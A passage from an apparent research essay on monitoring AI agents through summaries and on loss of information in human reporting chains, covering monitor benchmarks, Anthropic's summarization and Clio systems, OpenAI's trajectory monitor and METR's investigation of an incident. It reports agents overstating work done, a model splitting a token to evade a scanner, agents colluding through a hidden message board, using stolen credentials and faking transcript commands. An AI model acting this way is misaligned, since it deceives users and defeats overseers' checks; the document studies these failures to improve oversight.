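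Orchestrators that check subagents' reports can correct some errors. In the centralized systems that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) examines, the orchestrator compares the subagents' reasoning before combining it and can correct logical inconsistencies. Without such a check, individual agents' errors go straight into the combined result. The check works for errors that show up in the reports themselves, but it can miss a false claim that is consistent with the rest of a report, such as "I reviewed all 40 files" from a subagent that opened only 25.

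Access to the log doesn't guarantee a good check either. Advani gave five language models the full conversation and, in one condition, the exact task requirements, and had them judge whether the customer service agents had succeeded. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Judges were more likely to rate a task as completed if the agent used confident language, regardless of the outcome.

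A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The comparison favors the classifier, because it was trained on labeled examples and the judges were not. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer current. But if summarizers at higher levels respond to confident wording as these judges did, they will keep false claims of success more often than hesitant true statements, and the share of false claims will grow quickly with each level.

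Unreported gaps in file coverage have an easier remedy. Smyth's team measured coverage with a program that read the agents' logs. The same kind of program could attach a list of unopened files to each report, so no agent would have to decide whether the gap was worth mentioning.

### What another model can find in the record

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's outputs alone cannot reliably catch its errors. An overseer could instead have a second model read the record and pick out what the agent should have mentioned. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this by building AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 software examples. They gave the examples to eight models acting as monitors.

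The first set of tests concerns omitted requirements. The researchers deleted 484 requirements, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions, from detailed task documents that had matching code. The monitor reads the shortened document and the code, and has to find behavior in the code that the document no longer specifies. This imitates an agent that settles an open question without asking the user.

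In the second set, the document stays intact, but each program has five small, silent changes to its behavior, such as accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. All existing tests still pass, so a report of "all tests passed" would be true. A separate test for each change confirms that the program now behaves differently.

The third set uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to just before the objection and names the one decision the user most needs to confirm. For example, while cleaning up, an agent might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

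Monitors read the material either directly or through what Sun's team calls an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which a program builds without a language model. For sessions, the program groups each request with the agent's actions and responses and links every item to its source. It keeps the original wording, so it can't misstate an entry.

| Test set | What the score measures | Reading directly | With the graph |
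|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirements | F1, with half credit for partial matches | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Silent changes | 1 for explaining all five changes, 0.5 for four, otherwise 0 | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Decisions users objected to | 1 for a full match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a partial match, otherwise 0 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

These scores are not the share of decisions that the monitors found. In the third set, a score of 0.51 could mean that a monitor fully identified the decision in 51% of sessions and missed it in the rest, or that it got nearly every decision partly right. No monitor reading directly fully identified more than about half of the decisions. The weakest monitor, which scored 0.26, got between 26% and 52% of decisions at least partly right.

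The scores for silent changes understate how many changes the monitors explained, because a monitor that explains three of the five gets nothing. If all changes were equally hard and a monitor's successes were independent, a score of 0.69 would mean explaining about 87% of the changes, and 0.13 about 52%. But the monitors had the exact number of changes, which an overseer would not have.

The graph also helped more on the third set than the ranges show. It improved seven of the eight monitors and raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.47, with the largest gain for Claude Sonnet 5 (from 0.38 to 0.48). Two other models did the scoring, and one was noticeably stricter, but they agreed on which monitors improved. All the monitors ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low, so the same models might do better with more computation.

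Longer sessions were harder for the monitors. Sun and colleagues measured how often three of them cited at least one log entry from the reference answer. When these monitors read the sessions directly, the rate fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens. Using the graph raised the rate for the longest third to 53%. An 86,000-token session fits easily in a current model's context window, so this difficulty arises before an overseer needs layers of summaries.

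### False alarms

In the main tests, Sun and colleagues told monitors that every session contained a decision worth raising. A real overseer doesn't know whether a session contains one, so they also mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that contained none and asked three monitors to tell them apart.

| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged, reading directly | False alarms, reading directly | Sessions correctly flagged, with the graph | False alarms, with the graph |
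|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged almost everything, so its flags carried almost no information. GLM-5.3 improved the most with the graph. Suppose an overseer used GLM-5.3 with the graph on 8,000 sessions, and one in 100 contained a decision worth raising. It would flag about 43 of the 80 sessions that did and 1,270 of the others, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Someone would then have to read or summarize about 1,300 flagged sessions.

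Sun's team also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with software that required the agent to review its evidence before reporting. In one of five cases, the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored response. Codex told the user that the live connection remained untested when the review was required, but didn't disclose the problem otherwise. In the other four cases, Codex also disclosed the key problem only after a review. Each comparison uses a single pair of runs adapted from a known failure, so the cases show that such a review can work but not how often it does.

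### Tiers that read the original case

A hierarchy of agents can also improve on the work of its members. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built one for medical safety questions, in which agents play nurses, physicians and specialists in three tiers. Each agent rates a case's risk, gives its confidence and reasons, and says whether a higher tier should review it. The higher tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. A final agent then writes the assessment.

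In a later abstract, Kim's team credits this structure with absorbing up to 24% of individual agents' errors before they compound. The figure applies to the whole hierarchy, not only its lower tiers. Since it is a maximum, at least 76% of the errors remained. A net figure would also subtract any correct judgments that became wrong after discussion among the agents.

The result is consistent with the rule that later levels cannot recover what earlier ones dropped, because agents at every tier analyze the original case. The final agent receives the case along with the opinions from lower tiers. If a nurse agent overlooks a drug interaction and reports that the prescription looks fine, a specialist agent can still find the interaction in the patient's details, but an overseer who reads only the report cannot.

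Rereading is practical here because each case is short. The combined logs of many agents are far too long to reread in full, so an upper level could reread only the parts that a lower level had flagged. The tiered system has a milder form of this limit, because if no agent flags a case, it skips the higher tiers and only the final agent looks at it again.

Some of the results help in deciding where to spend effort. Removing the three agents in the lowest tier reduced safety more than removing the single specialist at the top, but that compares three agents with one. A fairer test varied which models worked at each tier. Putting the strongest models at the bottom was nearly as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, while putting the weakest there was less safe. This fits the evidence from book summaries that better work at level 1 also helps the level above.

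Kim's team also simulated a bias toward good news by adding agents instructed to rate risks as low, justify doing little and resist passing cases up. Safety fell as the share of these agents rose, but it stayed higher than in two other multi-agent systems. Access to the original case probably helps here too, because agents in a higher tier can disagree with a reassuring report only if they have another source of information.

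### Reports that keep the lower levels open

People need access to the record for the same reason. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers whose agents worked for from a few minutes to more than 19 hours at a time. All 12 researchers had trouble recovering what an agent had decided and why. Those with the longest runs spent more than two hours making sense of each run.

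Asking the agent to explain helps only if the person knows what to ask. Suh's team describes an agent that studies a question overnight and produces 46 experiments and 166 reports. During that work, it narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. A researcher who doesn't suspect the threshold is unlikely to ask about it.

Their system, Atlas, shows such a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Each decision links to the papers, experiments and reports that came from it, and a reader can follow the links in either direction. In a test with 14 researchers, each reviewed one run with Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with the agent's files. Both versions included the full transcript. Participants said Atlas gave them a clearer view of the agent's decisions and how these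 served the research goal, with much less effort.

These are the participants' own ratings, which may not match how many errors they would find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a Microsoft project, tested how well people find errors made by agents that operate a computer. People missed small but important errors in the existing wordy display and could rely too much on a result if the overall process looked reasonable. They asked for a short overview with the option to look deeper. With a new interface based on these findings, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments of whether the agent had succeeded were not meaningfully more accurate.

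Access to the lower levels may therefore make people more comfortable with an agent's report without making them better at judging it. A stricter test of Atlas would plant an important decision in a run, leave it out of the agent's summary, and count how many readers find it.

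## Layered summaries in deployed monitoring systems

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking, typing and reading the screen. Some misuse of this ability can't be detected from a single interaction. A click on a web page might be part of a software test, or one of thousands of fraudulent clicks on an advertisement. Anthropic's usual classifiers score one interaction at a time, so the company supplemented them with a two-level summary tree. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes this monitoring system.

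### From single interactions to a usage report

At level 1, a model reads one prompt and Claude's response. Together these can total hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, which the model condenses to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

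At level 2, a model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks the user's activity down by type, analyzes potential harms, and cites representative interactions.

The summarizer also rates harm in tiers, using definitions and examples in its instructions. It can rate single interactions or whole usage reports, and the ratings determine which cases go to human reviewers. It is also instructed to flag obviously harmful behavior that no definition covers. This is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions didn't mention.

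A reviewer starts with the usage report. If they agree that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited interactions to check the report's evidence, and a random sample of others to help judge whether that evidence is typical.

### What the accuracy figures imply

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared level 1 summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal attack exercises and real use. They graded each summary for accuracy (no invented content) and completeness (nothing important missing) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm. Both figures include summaries graded "Mostly", which allows minor deficiencies.

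The summarizer was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models probably do better, but Anthropic does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures for the system.

At these rates, a usage report based on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 inaccurate summaries and 6 incomplete ones. Some summaries may have both faults, so between 12 and 18 of the 300 would be unreliable.

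A broad pattern easily survives this. If a user posted spam in 270 of the 300 interactions, at least 252 summaries would still show it, even if all 18 faulty summaries hid spam. A single serious event appears in only one summary. If the event is as easy to summarize as an average interaction, the chance that this summary is incomplete is 2%, but the merge may still drop the event when it combines all 300 summaries into the usage report. If the merge keeps 90% of such events, 88% reach the reviewer, and if it keeps half, 49% do.

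Anthropic published no error rate for level 2, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer. Sumers and colleagues explain that usage reports are harder to grade because they contain more abstract inferences. They call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", based on the reviewers' experience. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings for usage reports but gave no figures.

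If the level 1 summarizer rates a single interaction as dangerous, the system can skip the merge and send the interaction straight to a person. This works for an attempt to buy explosives, but not for an interaction that looks harmful only alongside others.

### Repeated behavior and distributed signals

Sumers and colleagues say that summarizing the summaries makes it possible to detect click farms, which generate fraudulent clicks on advertisements. The signal survives level 1 because the summarizer has to fill in the user's intent and the outcome every time, so it records an ordinary click on an advertisement when it has nothing more interesting to report. The next level then receives 300 nearly identical entries, which are hard to overlook. Without those required fields, the theoretical argument that distributed signals disappear at level 1 would apply, because each click looks too unimportant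 to mention.

For a repeated pattern to show up, the level 1 summaries must keep the details that repeat, such as the website and the button, even when they seem harmless. If the summarizer replaces those details with a guess at the intent, such as "tested a web page", 300 such summaries look like ordinary software testing. The merge must also bring related interactions together. If it groups them by user, a click farm that spreads its clicks over 300 accounts leaves only one click in each user's report.

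The click farm is an illustration, and Sumers and colleagues don't report catching one. Excluding known testers, the most harmful behavior they saw was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Clio, another Anthropic system, provides better evidence. It groups conversations by similarity instead of by user. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that the system found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

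The signal in this case was the topic, the one thing a conversation summary is almost certain to include. Clio would have had more trouble linking accounts that shared only some small detail.

### How Anthropic validated Clio

Clio first has a model summarize some aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses these to group similar conversations into clusters. Another model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, a model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

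Reviewers checked the stages separately. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries, half chosen at random and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They also checked the cluster titles and 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, about 3% of which were wrong or doubtful.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio from end to end by generating nearly 39,000 artificial conversations in 15 languages, half on ordinary topics and half on concerning ones, and measuring how often it put a conversation in the right category.

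| Check | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Title of broader heading is accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Right category, end to end | 94% | 84% |

Conversations with concerning content scored higher than ordinary ones in two of the three separate checks but ten percentage points lower in the end-to-end test. The results aren't entirely comparable, because the separate checks used real conversations and the end-to-end test used artificial ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's tendency to avoid harmful content, which may also have made the artificial conversations worse. Even so, the separate checks alone would not have led anyone to predict the drop.

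The end-to-end test was also easier than oversight in some respects. A summary can contain several factual errors and still be assigned to the right category. The test also gave Clio the correct top-level categories to choose from, whereas in normal use a model has to create them.

Most failures in summarizing real conversations occurred when a long conversation covered several topics and the summary left some out. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, which is the right bias for a safety monitor as long as the model recognizes the harm.

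Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a behavior is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio has these limits because the model that names a cluster sees only a sample of the cluster's summaries. Even if the sample includes a summary of the one dangerous conversation, the title has to describe what most of the summaries have in common.

Anthropic now also studies agents at scale. One privacy-preserving analysis covered about 400,000 coding sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Clio's accuracy figures may not apply to such work. Tamkin and colleagues estimated their costs for conversations of about 1,000 tokens, and coding sessions can be many times longer and cover many more topics.

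### Why flagged cases hide the missed ones

Suppose a monitoring system flags 100 users, and reviewers confirm that 80 of them broke the rules. The reviewers then know that the system's precision is 80%, but they can't tell from these reviews what share of all rule-breakers it caught. That share is 80% if 100 users broke the rules in all, and 10% if 800 did.

In Anthropic's process for monitoring computer use, reviewers can miss harms that a summary omits, because they open the original interactions only after they agree that the usage report looks suspicious. If a summary reports a harm that didn't happen, the reviewer can find the error by following the citation, but an omitted harm gives the reviewer no reason to check. The random sample of interactions doesn't solve this, since reviewers look at it only after a report has raised suspicion.

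Measured recall can be misleading for the same reason. Sumers and colleagues compared the harm ratings with human reviewers' judgments. If a report omits the harm, the reviewer will probably judge the user harmless. The rating then matches that judgment, and the missed case is counted as correct.

People could read some of the unflagged traffic, but Sumers and colleagues argue against relying on this because it raises privacy concerns and there is far too much traffic. A small random sample would avoid the volume problem but would rarely include a rare event, so the rarer the event, the larger the sample has to be.

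Clio offers a partial alternative. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, whether or not the safety classifiers had flagged it. On 200 conversations, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. They then looked for clusters that the model rated as concerning but the classifiers rarely flagged. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

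This finds missed conversations without starting from the flags, and people mostly read about clusters instead of private conversations. It fails if the model and the classifiers miss the same kinds of conversations. It can also find only categories of missed conversations, not isolated cases.

Planted cases are another option. Anthropic's validation of its computer use summaries included interactions from internal attack exercises, where the team already knew what a good summary should mention. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

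Two episodes from 2026 show how long a monitoring failure can last when people wait for a flag before reading the record. In April, Anthropic's models were involved in the first of several incidents during security evaluations. Nobody detected it for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts, which had contained the evidence all along, on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier.

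In the other episode, the monitor wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes 11 months of exchanges without those filters. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters were classifiers, not summarizers, but either kind of monitor produces no flags both when it is switched off and when it finds nothing wrong. A planted test case sent through the system every day would have revealed within a day that the filters were off.

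The same problem arises when the monitor works but covers only part of the activity. Anthropic says in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its offline monitoring, which examines activity after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. An overseer who reads "no incidents this month" needs to know what share of the sessions the monitoring covered.

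### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI built the monitor after it had to pause internal use of the model. In one case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the scanner never received the whole token.

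A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss this, since each action may look acceptable on its own. The new monitor reads the entire trajectory (everything the agent has done so far) and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the session and decides whether the agent should continue.

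Reading the trajectory itself avoids the losses from summarizing, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitor handles a trajectory longer than its context window, which an agent working for days or weeks can easily produce. The monitor would then have to read in sections or rely on a summary of the earlier work, and a token fragment from the first day is the kind of detail such a summary would drop.

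OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, though OpenAI published no rates. It judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to connect to its user's other machines, or to try to connect to other employees' machines, but did both.

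This test measures recall, which most monitoring reports omit, but every situation in it came from an incident that people had already noticed, so the results provide little evidence about kinds of misbehavior that nobody has caught yet. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions, so the test doesn't show exactly what the monitor would have done in the original incidents.

OpenAI has since tuned the system to interrupt less often and says this did not weaken the safeguards. That claim is hard to verify because users notice every false alarm, which stops their work, but usually don't notice missed cases. A team that responds mainly to user reports will therefore tend to make the monitor less sensitive.

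### METR's reading of 70,000 messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, studied the record in six days at OpenAI's offices.

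The researchers started from 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. Most were fragments of files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 31 years to read them.

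They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed several layers of subagents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the researchers to read themselves. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computation and produced well over 1,000 pages of reports. At 500 words a page, those reports alone would take more than 33 hours to read.

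The researchers found it hard to spot-check the reports. The agents wrote to each other in dense abbreviations that made little sense without context, and the analysis was often difficult to follow too. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The analysis agents made both main types of error. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

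The reports were also biased, with GPT-5.6 Sol often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behavior was.

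A second reader therefore adds little if it has the same bias as the first. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it can't rule out deliberately misleading analysis, although it found no specific case of lying.

Some agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another, so even a perfect summary of such a passage would have been wrong. A search by GPT-5.6 Sol found faked commands in 96 transcripts. It missed other cases that the researchers knew of, including one by the agent that started the message board, so 96 is a minimum. All the faked commands they found were small, easily recognized tests, but more careful fakes would be harder to find.

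One check didn't depend on what the analysis agents reported. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the point where an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the collection contained a bit over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had small gaps. The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, so one can be used to find what is missing from the other. It measures how complete the collection was, but not how accurately the analysis agents described it.

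OpenAI's account offers only limited confirmation of METR's findings. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that METR's assessment informed its analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents.

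## Studies and inquiries on human reporting chains

METR compared its analysis agents with a human researcher who would have read the record directly. People also lose and change information when they rely on each other's accounts instead, and psychologists have studied this for about a century. Organizations add another problem, because the people who pass on a report often stand to gain or lose from its contents.

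### Retelling from person to person

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made the standard method famous in his 1932 book *Remembering*. One person reads a story or looks at a drawing and reproduces it from memory, the next person works from that reproduction, and so on. In one chain, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, and it ended up as a recognizable cat.

Bartlett described such changes without calculating a rate of loss. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints his summary. He reported that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that people even reversed opinions and conclusions. Those retelling the material were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, so they couldn't warn the next person about losses they hadn't noticed.

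Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments do not show that memory is always unreliable, although textbooks often cite them as proof. Bartlett chose folk tales from unfamiliar cultures partly because he expected them to change, and his participants wrote their versions alone instead of telling them to a listener. He also reported accurate recall, including by a woman who, about ten years after first reading a story, remembered two proper names from it. People retell a familiar urban legend more accurately than Bartlett's best-known tale, and they take more care in front of a strict audience.

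Schramm (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprints a 1945 paper in which Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured how much detail is lost as people retell an account. They projected a picture on a screen, and someone described about 20 of its details to a participant who couldn't see it. That participant repeated the description to a second, and so on through six or seven people in all. More than 40 groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officials. In the 11 experiments behind their retention curve, about 70% of the details were gone after five or six retellings, even though hardly any time passed between hearing and telling. Losing about 20% of the remaining details at each retelling would give the same total.

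The first retellings lost the most detail, and the last two versions in a chain resembled each other more than any earlier pair did. Allport and Postman explained that a short account is easy to repeat and has few details left to lose.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, found a similar pattern in ordinary conversation. They ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Of these, 13 reached the next position and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces of information,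 two of which reached the end.

Across all the chains, the probability of losing a piece of information was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per conversation. This matches the compaction experiment with ProgramBench. Both results may occur because selecting from a long source is harder than repeating a short message.

The leveling off may not occur in a summary tree. The retellers never had to merge 20 accounts into one, so once a message was short, it could stay the same length.

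### What survives and what grows

Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how well different kinds of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes, survived, but the overall message became more negative. According to their fitted curves, the number of reassuring statements at the tenth position was 11% of that at the first, compared with 24% for alarming statements. Participants who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to filter out more reassuring statements, although the correlation was weak (0.25).

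The chains also diverged in content. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. Someone who read the final messages of several chains would therefore find many different facts but a widely shared sense of danger. They could mistake that shared tone for independent confirmation, even if it came mostly from attitudes the participants had in common. In a later experiment of this type, showing people the original information again did not reduce the bias. Returning source text to the upper levels of a summary tree might not remove a bias there either.

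In Allport and Postman's experiments, the details that survived were often unusual or conspicuous. The word "remonstrating" lasted through one entire chain, apparently because it was uncommon. Labels at the beginning, such as "this is a battle scene", also survived. Participants changed other details to fit the main theme. One picture showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but participants usually reported that it carried medical supplies. This kind of error is dangerous for an overseer because the detail that doesn't fit may be the one that needs investigating. For example, a summarizer might change "the agent deleted the failing test" to "the agent repaired the failing test" because the rest of the session was about repairs.

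False details can also become a larger share of a report without increasing in number. In *Bartlett revisited* (2014), people recalled lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", which tend to make people falsely remember an associated word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". As the lists passed from person to person, the number of correct words fell at each step, but the number of false ones held steady. The false share therefore rose, as it does in a summary tree whose summarizers keep false claims more often than true ones. When the same person recalled a list several times, the number of correct words did not decline, so the losses came from passing the list between people, not from repeated recall.

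Laboratory experiments may exaggerate these effects. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a real community and found no sign of distortion as it spread. Allport and Postman had expected their experiments to understate distortion, because participants were trying to be accurate and repeated the account immediately. But they also noted that listeners could not ask questions, as people can in everyday life. Questions may have kept the planted rumor accurate, or it may have been short enough to repeat without error.

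Allport and Postman's own study later changed in the retelling. Treadway and McCloskey (1989), in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance*, found that researchers were relying on inaccurate accounts of the experiment and citing it as evidence that racial stereotypes cause eyewitnesses to make dramatic errors. No one in the chains was an eyewitness, since even the first person had only heard a description of the picture. Researchers could have caught these errors by reading the original paper, which was available the whole time.

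### Conclusions without their evidence

A report can lose important information even if nobody misremembers anything. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) calls one such process *uncertainty absorption*, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. For example, a loan officer might study a company's accounts and send the bank's director only the words "sound borrower".

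The director can't judge the conclusion from those two words and has to rely on what they know about the officer, which gives the officer a lot of influence over the decision. This reliance is also the reason for having a loan officer, since a director who had to read every set of accounts could approve few loans.

A report can become misleading when the next person treats its conclusion as certain. Suppose the officer is 80% sure that each of four borrowers is sound, and a manager combines the four reports into "all four borrowers are sound". If the four cases are independent, the probability that this is true is only 41%. The manager has repeated every conclusion correctly, so comparing the combined report with the four short ones would reveal no mistake. Stating the 80% would take only a few characters, but the officer has to include it and everyone above has to keep it.

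### Williamson's limit on the size of firms

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's findings to explain why firms don't grow forever. As a firm adds ranks, more people relay information to the top and instructions to the workers. He defined control as the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. He multiplied this share across ranks, as in the survival formula for a summary tree, and assumed that nothing systematically corrects the losses.

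Adding a rank lets a firm employ many more workers, but it reduces the share of everyone's work that serves the goals of the people at the top. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, pay rises by half at each rank, and a worker who did exactly what the top intended would bring in twice their wage after other costs. Williamson's formula then gives the following results.

| Control kept at each rank | Most profitable number of ranks | Production workers |
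|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 100 |
| 90% | 5 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 11 | 10 billion |

Raising control from 90% to 95% makes the best firm size a million times larger. At 95%, the best size exceeds the world's population, so control loss does not limit the firm in practice.

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller questioned the assumption that losses only accumulate, and argued that effective monitoring could offset them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. Their reply works if the superior has only the copy, but a manager who visits the factory has a second source of information, as does an overseer who reads the original record.

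They also extend the model over time. Their simulated superior uses reports from a subordinate to give orders and to decide what to ask next. If the reports are poor, the questions become less relevant and the answers less useful. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control eventually collapsed and did not recover.

The collapse depends on the later version's assumption that answers deteriorate faster than questions. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control varied without collapsing. The researchers considered the later assumption more realistic because people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. The simulation therefore doesn't show that organizations must fail. But overseers face the same loop if they use summaries to decide which parts of the record to check, because a misleading summary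 can lead them to check the wrong parts.

### Bad news on its way up

William Read (1962) studied 52 pairs of managers and their superiors at three industrial companies, where people had a stake in the message, as participants in retelling experiments usually do not. He measured the accuracy of communication by how well each pair agreed on which of the manager's problems at work were the most difficult. The more a manager wanted to be promoted, the less accurate the superior's understanding of those problems tended to be, especially if the manager did not trust the superior.

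This doesn't prove that ambitious managers hid their problems, because they might have had different kinds of jobs or discussed other matters with their superiors. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) addressed this doubt with three laboratory experiments in which participants chose what to pass on to someone above, below or beside them in an organization. Both the direction and their trust in the recipient affected their choices. Those with little trust held back more, particularly information that made them look bad. However, the participants were role-playing, so their choices carried no risk to their careers.

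Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That figure can't be converted into a survival rate, because an employee who kept quiet once in ten years counts the same as one who does so every week.

Even a modest bias would compound over several ranks. If each of four ranks passed on 95% of good news and 80% of bad news, 81% of the good news and 41% of the bad news would reach the top. If a workplace had equal amounts of both, about two-thirds of the news reaching the person in charge would be good, even though every statement in the report was true.

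The triclosan chains had the opposite bias, with warnings surviving retelling better than reassurances. Incentives could explain the difference. People might lose a promotion by telling a superior about trouble in their own project, but they risk nothing by warning a stranger about a chemical. Whether bad news is amplified or softened along a chain may therefore depend on whom it reflects on, so a bias measured in one setting may not hold in another.

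### The foam strike on *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers analyzed the strike while the shuttle was in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) later traced how their analysis reached mission managers.

The engineers used a program called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have penetrated the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. On one slide, they noted that the strike was far outside the conditions in the program's test data. The foam might have had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch pieces used in the tests. This qualification was at the bottom of the slide, under a title stating that the test data indicated conservatism, meaning that the program was more likely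 to overestimate the damage than to underestimate it.

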